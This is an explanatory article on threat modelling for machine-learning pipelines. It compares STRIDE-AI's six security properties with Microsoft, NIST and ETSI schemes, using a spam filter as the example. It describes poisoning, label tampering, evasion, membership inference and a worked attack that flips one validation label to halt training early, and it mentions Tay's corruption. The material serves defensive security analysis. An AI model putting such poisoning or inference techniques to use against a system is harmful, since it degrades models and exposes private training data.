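# Threat modelling for machine-learning pipelines that starts from security properties

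## Machine-learning pipelines, security properties and threat modelling

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, from a system's design, how its security could fail and what its builders should do about it. It was developed for ordinary software, where an attacker usually has to find a mistake in the code or get past a login. Machine-learning systems can also be attacked through their data, because anyone who can influence the data a model learns from can change its behaviour without touching the code. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own engineers, called data poisoning (corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves) the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. It attributed the threat to a lack of standard defences and a habit of training on unvetted public data.

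*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) proposes that engineers look for such threats by first stating what must stay true of each valuable part of the system during an attack. A threat is then anything that would make one of those statements false. Engineers could also collect every published attack and check the system against each.

### The pipeline and what it produces

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns a problem and raw data into a deployed model, and then keeps the model fit for use. The stages below are Mauri and Damiani's, with a spam filter added as an illustration. A spam filter is a classifier, meaning that it takes an input (an email) and returns one of a fixed set of labels ("spam" or "not spam").

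| Stage | What happens for the spam filter | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The mail provider decides what counts as spam, how many good messages it can afford to lose and which privacy rules apply | Requirements |
| Data management | Engineers gather messages from several sources and clean them into a consistent form | Raw data and a cleaned data set |
| Model learning | Engineers choose a type of model, and a learning algorithm adjusts it until its guesses match the labels on example messages | Labelled data, validation data, a trained model |
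| Tuning | Engineers adjust the settings that govern training (hyper-parameters) and may add altered copies of messages for variety | Hyper-parameters, augmented data |
| Deployment | The filter sorts live mail | Inferences: a verdict on each message |
| Maintenance | Engineers watch the filter's performance and retrain it when spammers change their wording | Held-out test cases, further inferences, a retrained model |

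Validation data are labelled messages that engineers keep apart from the training set and use, among other things, to decide when to stop training. Held-out test cases are inputs of special interest, such as messages from a hospital, that the filter must classify correctly, whatever its average accuracy.

Real systems have more parts than six stages suggest. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a typical production pipeline, using Uber's and Google's platforms as its reference. These include a store of prepared input variables that several models share, a repository of past models and a monitor for falling performance. A production pipeline retrains automatically on live data, whereas a researcher runs a pipeline by hand, on one machine, with a fixed data set. A spam filter that retrains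 every night can therefore take in poisoned messages that no person has looked at, unless the component that checks fresh data catches them.

### Five terms and how they connect

An asset is anything in the pipeline that has value and needs protection. Mauri and Damiani sort assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, so both the messages and the people who label them are assets. A security property is a condition that an asset must still meet under attack. A threat is a potential violation of an asset's security property, and a vulnerability is a weakness in the asset that a threat can exploit. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful.

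Suppose the spam filter learns from users' reports of messages as "spam" or "not spam". The asset is the set of labelled messages built from these reports. It needs integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to change or add to it improperly. The threat is tampering with the labels. The vulnerability is that the provider counts every report equally, including those from new accounts. A spammer exploits it by opening a thousand accounts, sending them his own advertisements and marking every one "not spam". One possible control is to ignore reports from new accounts. Another, which Marshall and colleagues list among the defences against poisoning, is to reject training samples that make the model worse.

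Some threats call for a response other than this kind of control. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists four responses in order of preference: redesign the system to remove the threat, apply a standard measure, devise a special measure (with caution), or accept the risk under a stated policy. The mail provider could redesign its system by removing the button.

Much of the method depends on how a threat is defined. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. An analyst can list such threats without stating what the system is supposed to preserve. Bitton and colleagues, adapting an ontology from the US standards institute NIST, define a threat as the potential violation of a security property, so the analyst has to name a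 property before listing any threats to it.

### STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg's paper also introduced STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types. It appeared in an internal company journal on 1 April 1999 and, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not made public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted product teams to go through the list during design, before looking for weaknesses in the finished code.

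*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and two colleagues at Microsoft, explicitly pairs threats with security properties. It suggests that the biggest problem in designing secure software might be the lack of any criterion of success, since avoiding security failures requires some idea of what security looks like. It offers six properties as that criterion. No function call can supply a property such as integrity, but a programmer can examine each part of the system for ways in which the property might be lost, which STRIDE names.

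| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An attacker's machine poses as the filter and returns "not spam" for everything |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder switches labels in the training set |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee loosens the filter, deletes the log entry and denies having done it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider works out from the filter's answers that a certain private email was in the training data |
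| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of enormous messages ties up the filter and mail stops arriving |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A user who may only report spam gains the power to replace the model |

Mauri and Damiani keep this pairing and call the six properties CIA³-R, after their initials. They rename one property, replacing Hernan and colleagues' "authentication" with "authenticity". Authentication concerns the identity of users, whereas authenticity here concerns whether an output really came from the model. They also redefine the other properties for machine learning.

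In Microsoft's practice, the analyst applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Each kind of element has a standard set of threats. Processes face all six STRIDE threats, data stores and data flows face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties face spoofing and repudiation. The procedure is easy to teach by design. Shostack describes it as a way for engineers with only a little security knowledge to find the important threats. But it gives a training set the same threats as any other data store. Mauri and Damiani instead have the analyst choose security properties for each asset, so two data stores in the same diagram can have different threats.

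Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, call STRIDE a de facto baseline, but they also cite an earlier evaluation that found it rather slow and prone to missing threats. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove that parts which are each safe from spoofing remain safe when combined into a larger system. In their experience, threats often appear when the parts are combined.

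### The five steps

Mauri and Damiani use a five-step process from a 2005 paper by Myagmar, Lee and Yurcik as their overall procedure. The steps below apply it to the spam filter.

1. State the objectives, meaning the security properties the system should have. The provider might decide that nobody may alter the training labels without permission and that the filter must keep working during a flood of mail.
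2. Survey the system. The analyst lists the assets, the links between them and the links to outside systems, including the report button and any data bought from another company.
3. Decompose it, selecting the assets that matter for the security analysis. The labelled messages stay in; the office printer does not.
4. Identify the threats that could make an asset fail its objectives. Integrity of the labels gives tampering, and availability of the filter gives denial of service.
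5. Identify the vulnerabilities. The analyst takes each threat and asks whether known attacks show that this particular system is open to it. Here the equal weight given to new accounts comes to light.

An older process, set out in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, also starts by identifying valuable assets, then moves to an architecture diagram, decomposition and threats. It lacks the initial statement of objectives.

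The order is less strict in practice than in theory. Mauri and Damiani describe the pipeline and its assets before they define any property. Their analyst lists the assets, then assigns each one some of the six predefined properties. The properties required of an asset form its property profile. "Properties first" therefore means that the analyst settles the profile after examining the system but before looking for threats. The five steps end at vulnerabilities, so the analyst has to choose controls afterwards.

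### Starting from properties or from known attacks

Shostack distinguished between threat modelling centred on assets, attackers and software, and said that no single approach was best. STRIDE-AI is asset-centred, whereas most of the better-known material on machine-learning security starts from a list of things that can go wrong.

The clearest case of threat modelling that starts from an existing list is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced its forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint effort with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations. Microsoft and MITRE seeded the matrix with attacks that they had vetted as effective against production systems, so an analyst who works from it knows that every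 entry is realistic. In 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning instead examined the design of a generic machine-learning system and identified 78 risks, from which it drew a top ten. These risks come from studying a design rather than from recorded attacks, but an analyst who uses them still starts from someone else's list.

Microsoft's own guidance is based on a classification of failures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system does something formally correct but unsafe. Marshall and colleagues then organised their threat-modelling advice around the attacks and attached defences to them. This is an advantage over stating properties alone, because an engineer worried about someone probing a classifier for blind spots can read that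 a minimum delay between queries will slow the attacker down.

In Microsoft's approach, Siva Kumar and colleagues define confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine-learning systems, and mark each intentional failure with the property it compromises. Mauri and Damiani's objection that the approach does not deal with the definition of security properties is therefore too strong. But Siva Kumar and colleagues use these properties only to label attacks already on their list, not to find attacks or to work out which properties a given asset needs.

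The labels do not always follow from the definitions. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, yet they class the perturbation attack, in which the attacker alters a query to get the answer he wants, as a breach of integrity. A spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a filter has modified his own email, not the provider's system. By their count, seven of the 11 intentional failures involve no breach of access or authorisation in the traditional sense, so definitions inherited from ordinary software fit them badly.

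Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify it under confidentiality. But Marshall and colleagues, who include Siva Kumar and were writing in the same month, call it "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leave the response to privacy staff. If a provider had written down at the start that the filter must reveal nothing about its training messages, it would have to treat membership inference as a threat, whichever department handled it.

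Mauri and Damiani put properties first to help security practitioners who have to deal with machine-learning systems. They think the variety of published attacks has left these practitioners unsure how to respond. A property gives the analyst something to check and, they argue, some guidance in choosing controls. They also think the six properties need adapting to the particular ways in which machine-learning assets fail.

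Starting from properties also makes it easier to cover everything. Mauri and Damiani describe seven kinds of data asset. Checking each against six properties gives 42 questions, and an analyst can work through all of them, dismissing many at a glance. A list of attacks can't be completed in this way, because researchers keep adding to it. The weakness is that a threat such as "tampering with labelled data" doesn't specify how a spammer would do it or whether he could, so in step five the analyst returns to the known attacks. An asset missing from the survey also gets no questions. Properties and attack catalogues are better seen as serving different purposes in one analysis. Establishing whether starting with the properties finds more threats would require a comparison with other methods. Mauri and Damiani's 2021 paper illustrates the method on one industrial case and makes no such comparison.

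The general idea has since gained support. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel argue for an asset-centred approach now that AI agents act through existing applications. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines a security failure by its result, a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity.

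### STRIDE-AI and its namesake

STRIDE-AI redefines the six properties in STRIDE for machine learning and adds a procedure for deriving threats from assets. The analyst lists the assets at each pipeline stage, considers how each can fail, identifies the properties each failure would violate, and finds the threats paired with those properties. Mauri, of the University of Milan, and Damiani, of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, presented it in 2021 and published an extended version in 2022. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues include both versions among the eight studies in their review. They record that each version was evaluated with a case study and has no supporting software tool.

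Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) also use the name STRIDE-AI, but for a separate framework for assessing generative AI. Their reference list does not include Mauri and Damiani. Below, "STRIDE-AI" refers only to the method of 2021 and 2022, and "the 2026 framework" refers to the other.

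## Defining security properties for each asset in the pipeline

Mauri and Damiani define the six properties in the same words in their 2021 paper and its extended 2022 version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*. The table closely paraphrases their definitions.

| Property | STRIDE-AI definition |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably generated the output it delivers |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that goes into or comes out of any stage of the model's life |
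| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Confidentiality | Running the model on an input exposes nothing except that input and the output |
| Availability | Given inputs, the model computes useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise |
| Authorization | Only authorised parties can send the model inputs and receive its outputs |

Integrity is the only one of the six properties that concerns information in general. The other five concern a model and its outputs, but Mauri and Damiani also apply them to assets such as a requirements document or raw emails. They call most of the definitions "hopefully self-explanatory", but the definitions seem less clear when applied to these assets. To decide whether a spam filter's raw emails are "available", for example, an analyst first has to adapt the definition, perhaps to "the emails are good enough to train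 a useful filter".

### Integrity

An intruder who switches labels in the training set clearly breaches integrity. But suppose the mail provider buys labelled messages from a data company, and a spammer bribes one of the company's employees to label his advertisements "not spam". The resulting filter is just as bad, but the definition, read literally, covers only unauthorised third parties. Because the provider authorised the company to supply labels, the poisoned batch does not count as a breach of integrity. Neither do the reports from the spammer with a thousand accounts, since every account holder has permission to press the report button.

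This is a serious gap, because attackers have often poisoned models through access that anyone could have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, describes several incidents in which attackers used a system's normal inputs. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours by talking to it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

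An analyst can keep the definition by narrowing the authorisation. If the data company may supply only labels that its staff assigned honestly, the bribed employee's labels are unauthorised. The provider then needs a way to examine the labels themselves, since checking who sent them will not reveal the bribe.

Integrity can also be defined more broadly. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines it as assurance that information and processing methods are accurate and complete. A false label then breaches integrity whoever supplied it. ETSI also counts data degraded accidentally through careless collection as a loss of integrity. This definition covers the bribed employee, but it also makes every labelling mistake a security matter, which a security team may not want to handle.

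Evasion attacks, in which an attacker crafts an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output, cause a different difficulty because they do not violate integrity as STRIDE-AI defines it. For example, a spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a filter changes neither the training set nor the model, and the verdict is still the one the model computed.

Evasion also seems to leave a spam filter's availability intact. Mauri and Damiani's 2022 paper explains that availability implies that "the learnt boundary is essentially correct", and the boundary a model draws between spam and good mail is still essentially correct if it has one small hole. The paper lists evasion among the known attacks on deployed models, but it assigns deployed models all six properties, so an analyst can't tell from the list which of them evasion violates. The analyst would do better to write the missing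 condition, for example that no change which preserves a message's meaning may turn "spam" into "not spam".

### Availability

ETSI defines availability as it is usually understood in security, as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised entity. In STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani instead require the outputs to be useful. This is a sensible change for machine learning, since a model can fail completely while its server runs normally. Suppose an attacker adds so many randomly labelled messages to the training set that no filter trained on it can tell spam from good mail. The filter still answers every request in a few milliseconds, so it meets the usual definition of availability, but it breaches STRIDE-AI's because its answers are worthless.

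Being distinguishable from random noise is a very low bar, however. On 1,000 test messages, half of them spam, a filter that guesses at random will get about 500 right, and its chance of getting 600 or more right is below one in a billion. A filter that gets 600 right is therefore distinguishable from noise, yet it misjudges four messages in ten. A filter that labels every message "not spam" isn't random either, but it catches no spam. The definition therefore has to rely on the word "useful", which needs a numerical threshold, such as the share of spam the filter must catch and the share of good mail it may lose. The requirements stage has to set that threshold.

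The definition also omits time, so a filter that returns a correct verdict after three days satisfies it. Elsewhere, though, Mauri and Damiani say that a training library needs availability so that it can finish its task within the deadline. An analyst should include the deadline in the property.

### Authenticity, non-repudiation and authorization

To protect authenticity, the provider could digitally sign each verdict so that the mail server could detect a machine posing as the filter. The signature would not reveal that an intruder had replaced the model on the filter's own server, because that server would sign the false model's verdicts too. To rule this out, the provider has to specify which version of the model must have produced the verdict.

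In 2022 Mauri and Damiani added that authenticity implies "a degree of confidence in the validity of predictions", though they conceded that a loss of integrity may affect it. This blurs the useful distinction between authenticity and correctness. A poisoned filter can produce authentic verdicts that are wrong, so an analyst who treats authenticity as a sign of correctness may stop investigating too soon.

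Non-repudiation is similar to authenticity, but it has to hold even if one of the parties later lies. Suppose the filter discards a hospital's message and the provider claims that the recipient deleted it. If the provider and the recipient share a secret key for marking verdicts, the recipient can check that a verdict is genuine, but she can't prove it to a judge, since she could have made the mark herself. With a signature that only the provider can produce, she can prove that the verdict came from the provider.

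The definition covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't cover an employee who changes the model to loosen the filter and then denies it. The provider would have to add that nobody can deny a change they made to the model or its data.

Authorization fits a private model inside a company better than it fits a mail filter. Anyone who can send an email can give the filter an input, so the provider in effect authorizes everyone. A spammer can also open an account and see which of his messages reach the inbox, which makes him an authorized recipient of outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who can only send queries and see the answers can attempt some evasion attacks, many privacy attacks, and attacks that exhaust computing resources. Authorization, as defined, does not stop any of these when the attacker is a customer.

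If authorization covers only sending inputs and receiving outputs, it does not cover elevation of privilege by a user who gains the power to replace the model. The analyst would find that threat under integrity, or could extend authorization to cover training, configuring and replacing the model.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality is the only property that Mauri and Damiani define both in words and mathematically, and the two definitions differ. Under the definition in words, given in the table, running the model may expose only the input and the output. But an output can carry information about the training data, and membership inference often uses only inputs and outputs. A model could therefore satisfy this definition and still reveal that a particular email was in its training data.

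The mathematical definition of confidentiality compares two models. Let f be the training set, a list of labelled messages, and let F be the model trained on it. For any message m in f, let F′ be the model trained on f′, a copy of f in which a random entry r replaces m. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F at work can infer the same information about m as someone who observes F′. Since F′ was not trained on m, anything an observer learns about m from F′ must come from elsewhere, such as general patterns in spam. The definition therefore allows an observer to learn that messages about cheap watches are usually spam, but not that a particular message about watches was in the training set.

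Mauri and Damiani's example of a model that fails is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose a toy spam filter looks only at the number of links in a message, and its training set contains these three:

- 2 links, "not spam"
- 3 links, "spam" (this is m)
- 5 links, "not spam"

Given a message with 3 links, the filter F matches it to m and returns "spam". Suppose we replace m with a random entry, such as one with 9 links and the label "spam", and call the resulting filter F′. The nearest example to a message with 3 links is now the one with 2, so F′ returns "not spam", and this single query is enough to distinguish the two models.

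An observer can recover training examples as well as detect m. If the filter accepts fractional values, he can query it repeatedly and find that its answer switches at 2.5 and at 4, the midpoints between neighbouring examples. If he knows that the message with 2 links is in the set, because he reported it himself, he can work out that the next example has 2 × 2.5 − 2 = 3 links. He doesn't need this calculation if he has a copy of the filter. As Mauri and Damiani point out, anyone who receives a nearest-neighbour model also receives its data, because the model consists of its training examples and a rule for comparing them.

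Neither version covers plain theft, because an intruder who copies the training set from a disk has not run the model or watched it run. ETSI's definition, assurance that only those authorised can access the information, is less subtle but covers this case, so a provider needs both conditions.

### Differential privacy and the need for a tolerance

Taken literally, "the same information" is too strict, because a filter that met this requirement would learn nothing from its data. Suppose F and F′ must behave exactly alike for every possible training set and every message in it. (Training usually involves chance, so "alike" means that each possible behaviour has the same probability for F as for F′.) Replacing the first message with a random entry then leaves the filter's behaviour unchanged, and so does replacing each of the others in turn. By the end, the filter has been trained only on random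 entries and still behaves as it did at the start. The argument works from any starting set, so all training sets of that size produce the same filter.

A workable definition therefore has to let F and F′ differ slightly. When Mauri and Damiani described confidentiality in 2021 as an "achievable goal", they cited Cynthia Dwork's 2006 paper on differential privacy, which supplies the necessary tolerance. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two training sets f and f′ that differ in one entry and any set O of possible outcomes,

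Pr[M(f) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(f′) ∈ O]

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, which is the impossible demand again. At ε = 0.1, replacing one message can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely.

The small differences add up over many replacements, which makes learning possible. At ε = 0.1, replacing all the messages in a set of 10,000 can change the probability of a given filter by a factor of up to e^1000, which is practically no restriction. The filter can therefore depend heavily on the whole set but very little on any one message.

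The formula also limits membership inference. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the filter trains on the set containing m or on the set with m replaced. An attacker who knows both sets sees the resulting filter and guesses which set was used. The odds are even before he sees the filter, and by Bayes' rule, seeing it can multiply them by at most e^ε. He can therefore never be more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that he is right, and no strategy can give him a higher rate of correct guesses.

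| ε | Highest possible accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 19.61 | 99.9999997% |

These figures are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall well short of them. They also assume that the attacker starts with even odds that m was in the set. If he starts with a 1% suspicion instead, then at ε = 1 he can raise it to no more than 2.7%.

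The last value in the table is the one the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They explain that organisations often choose large values because small ones make the results less accurate, and that the theoretical analysis usually assumes the worst case. An ε of 19.61 guarantees almost nothing by itself, though the real protection may be considerably better. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring leakage, for example by planting artificial, easily recognised records in the training data and checking whether the model reveals them.

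A provider that writes "ε ≤ 1" into a property profile must also decide what counts as one entry. If it protects each message at ε = 0.1 and a user has 20 messages in the set, the protection for all of that user's messages together is only ε = 2. An attacker could then guess with up to 88% accuracy whether the user's mail was used.

Differential privacy protects individual training records but little else. Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to reconstruct a model or build a close equivalent. They also cite negative results on using it against property inference, which reveals facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of records from one group. STRIDE-AI also requires model parameters and hyper-parameters to be confidential, so the analyst needs a different test for them.

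### Property profiles of the data assets

Once the properties are defined, the analyst can give each asset a property profile. Mauri and Damiani provide a ready-made profile for each kind of asset, and the table shows those for the seven data assets in the 2021 paper.

| Data asset | Authenticity | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability | Authorization | Non-repudiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
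| Requirements | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Raw data | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Labelled data | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Augmented data | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Validation data | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Held-out test cases | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Inferences | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

The profiles reduce the 42 possible questions about these assets to 18. The 2022 paper leaves all seven profiles unchanged and adds one for pre-processed data, which need integrity and availability. It also gives profiles for six model assets and four artefacts, such as the hardware design.

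Validation data need integrity and availability. Integrity matters because these data determine when training stops, and changing even a single item may be enough to stop it too early, as Mauri and Damiani note. Availability matters because a filter that stops learning too early may be of little use.

Held-out test cases need integrity because an attacker who alters them can make a bad model look good. Mauri and Damiani give no reason for confidentiality, but without it, the company that builds the filter could learn which hospital messages the provider will test, make sure the filter passes those, and neglect the rest.

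The profile for labelled data is harder to understand. It contains authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, even though the mathematical definition of confidentiality is about training sets. Mauri and Damiani say that the definition also holds for validation and augmented data, but neither has confidentiality in its profile. The 2022 paper even rewords the definition so that the training set, rather than the model, counts as confidential, but leaves the profile unchanged. Raw data do require confidentiality, so a private email apparently needs it on arrival but not after being labelled.

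One could argue that the labelled messages need no confidentiality requirement because the leak happens through the deployed model. The 2022 paper requires all six properties for deployed models and lists membership inference among the attacks on them, so an analyst who works through every asset will find the threat. The 2021 paper gives profiles only for data assets, so an analyst using it could examine the labelled messages, find no confidentiality requirement and miss the threat.

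Other profiles conflict with the attacks that Mauri and Damiani list beside them:

- Raw data lack integrity, but the listed attacks include one in which the attacker secretly modifies raw data.
- Labelled data lack availability, but the list includes attacks that "target availability" by flooding the training set with random samples.
- Inferences lack confidentiality, but the list includes eavesdropping on them.

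Of the assets profiled in the 2022 paper, only deployed models have non-repudiation. No data asset has it, including inferences, even though its definition is about these outputs.

The ready-made profiles are best treated as a first draft. Mauri and Damiani's procedure allows for this, since the security expert chooses the properties of interest for each asset. In their industrial case, they assign integrity to raw data and non-repudiation to a stream of inferences. Omitting a property is worse than including an unnecessary one, which wastes only a few minutes. The analyst looks only for threats to the properties in the profile, so an omission can hide a whole class of attacks.

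It also helps to write each entry as a condition that somebody could check. For its labelled messages, the mail provider might write:

- **Authenticity:** every label comes from the account or company named beside it.
- **Integrity:** nobody can alter a label once it is in the set, and no single supplier, authorised or not, can raise the filter's error rate by more than one percentage point.
- **Confidentiality:** only the training team can read the set, and training satisfies ε ≤ 1 for all the messages of any one user.
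- **Availability:** a filter trained on the set catches at least 95% of spam and loses at most one good message in a thousand.

The figures are invented, and a real provider would have to debate them. But the bribed employee now breaches integrity if his labels do enough damage, and so does the spammer with a thousand accounts if the provider treats the accounts as one supplier. The later steps cover whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

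### Other ways of dividing up the properties

Most other schemes use three properties instead of six, and they disagree about where common attacks belong. An older convention separates integrity from availability by the kind of mistake the model makes. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, trace it to Barreno and colleagues, who were writing about systems that detect attackers. A spam filter's integrity is violated when spam gets through, and its availability is violated when it blocks so much good mail that people can no longer use it. The rule is clear for a spam filter but makes little sense for a model that sorts photographs of animals, where neither kind of mistake is a missed attack.

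Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, classify attacks by the damage they do. They put loss of integrity and loss of availability into one class, which covers malfunctions and exhausted resources, and loss of confidentiality into another, which covers leaks about the model, its training data or anything else. Combining integrity and availability avoids arguments about which of the two a wrong verdict violates. However, their detailed tables separate them, listing evasion and poisoning that cause malfunctions as attacks on both integrity and availability, and attacks that exhaust resources as attacks on availability alone.

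ETSI instead lists the security properties at risk at each stage of a model's life. Collecting and preparing data raise integrity problems, testing raises availability problems, and upgrades raise both. Training and deployment raise confidentiality, integrity and availability problems. For design and software building, ETSI finds only the problems that any software has. Engineers can use this arrangement to look up the risks at the stage they are working on, but it can put one attack under two headings. Poisoned data are an integrity problem when the provider collects them and an availability problem when they make the trained model give wrong answers.

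The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. For models that make predictions, it recognises three objectives: availability breakdown (disrupting the service), integrity violation (making the model produce the results the attacker wants) and privacy compromise (extracting restricted information). For generative AI it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around a model's restrictions on harmful uses. Evasion counts as an integrity violation under this scheme, because a spammer who gets past a filter has obtained the result he wants, whether or not he has altered any stored data.

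The table applies four of the schemes to the spam filter.

| Attack | STRIDE-AI | Kawamoto and colleagues | ETSI | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled word gets one advertisement past the filter | No clear breach | Integrity and availability | Availability, at the testing stage | Integrity |
| An intruder switches labels so that one spammer's mail gets through | Integrity | Integrity and availability | Integrity when preparing data, availability in training | Integrity |
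| An intruder adds random samples until the filter is useless | Integrity and availability | Integrity and availability | Integrity when preparing data, availability in training | Availability |
| Specially designed messages make the filter very slow | Availability, if the analyst adds a deadline | Availability | Availability, by its general definition | Availability |
| An outsider works out that a private email was in the training set | Confidentiality, in the mathematical version | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Privacy |

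NIST's approach handles evasion best, but it depends on knowing what an attacker wants, and it classifies attacks that someone has already described. Unlike NIST's approach, STRIDE-AI's profiles specify which properties the provider's labelled messages need, although some of the entries need correcting.

The six-property set also covers impersonation, forged records and stolen privileges, which the three-property schemes mostly leave to ordinary computer security. Kawamoto and colleagues refer developers to existing standards for such threats, and Vassilev and colleagues place them in traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable for a survey of machine-learning attacks, but a mail provider has to defend the whole system, including against attackers who can log in as an administrator and so don't need to poison anything.

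These differences can mislead an analyst who combines sources. If he finds evasion under "integrity" in NIST's taxonomy and then looks for ways to protect integrity as STRIDE-AI defines it, he will find access controls and signatures on stored data, which will not stop evasion by a misspelled advertisement.

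## Deriving threats from the ways each asset can fail

An analyst can use a property profile to identify threats such as "tampering with validation data", but the profile doesn't show what goes wrong when somebody tampers with the data. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani work this out with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering procedure that lists each asset's purpose, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. FMEA began in the military and spread to aerospace, nuclear electronics and car manufacturing, where engineers use it largely to anticipate defects and accidents.

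### The four steps

Mauri and Damiani divide the work among three kinds of people. For the spam filter, it might go as follows.

1. The owner of each category of assets lists every asset's functions. No two assets may have identical lists. The validation data, for example, have the function of showing when to stop training.
2. An action manager, who in a small company might be the engineer running the pipeline, adds what each function depends on, including functions of other assets. Validation data can show when to stop only if their labels are right, and some of those labels come from users' reports. These links form a function network.
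3. The action manager names the defects that could impair each function. Each defect is a failure mode, and the manager adds at least one cause or effect for it.
4. A security analyst maps the failure modes to threats, by way of the properties they violate.

Mauri and Damiani provide a list of questions to help with the first three steps. The questions about functions include "What is the asset supposed to do? What must the asset not do?" Those about failure modes include "How could the asset be abused or misused?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" For effects, the list starts with "What is the consequence of the failure?" and then covers the damage, from the asset itself up to the end user.

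The most useful question for security is what an asset must not do, because an asset that leaks information often still works perfectly. Mauri and Damiani answer that model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) should not reveal information about the training data. Only the question about abuse clearly implies an attacker.

The division of labour makes sense, since the data owners know what the data are for and the analyst knows about attacks. But the analyst comes last, so if the owner and the action manager never imagine that anyone would alter the validation data, the analyst has no such failure to map.

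### Validation data, worked through

Engineers use validation data as an unbiased check on a model during training. A model that trains for too long starts to memorise its training examples (over-fitting), and its errors on the validation data begin to rise. Engineers often stop training at that point, so a single altered validation item may end training early.

Suppose the mail provider has 1,000 validation messages. It counts the filter's errors on them after each pass through the training set, stops training the first time the count rises, and keeps the filter from the previous pass. The filter misclassifies one of these messages up to pass 4 and classifies it correctly from pass 5 onwards. An attacker flips that message's label.

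| Pass | Errors counted with correct labels | Errors counted with one label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 199 |
| 2 | 140 | 139 |
| 3 | 95 | 94 |
| 4 | 80 | 79 |
| 5 | 79 | 80 (training stops) |
| 6 | 62 | |
| 7 | 48 | |
| 8 | 41 | |
| 9 | 43 (training stops) | |

With its correct label, the message counted as an error at pass 4 but not at pass 5. Flipping the label reverses this, so the total number of errors rises by one between the two passes instead of falling by one. As a result, the provider keeps the filter from pass 4, which makes 80 errors when measured against the correct labels, instead of the filter from pass 8, which makes 41.

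With these invented figures, the attack works only because the attacker knows in advance which message the filter will learn at pass 5, and because the filter makes almost no progress on that pass. If the provider waited for two bad passes in a row before stopping, the attack would fail, because the count drops to 63 at pass 6. The known attacks that Mauri and Damiani describe alter a small fraction of the validation set, which is a more realistic threat than one perfectly chosen message.

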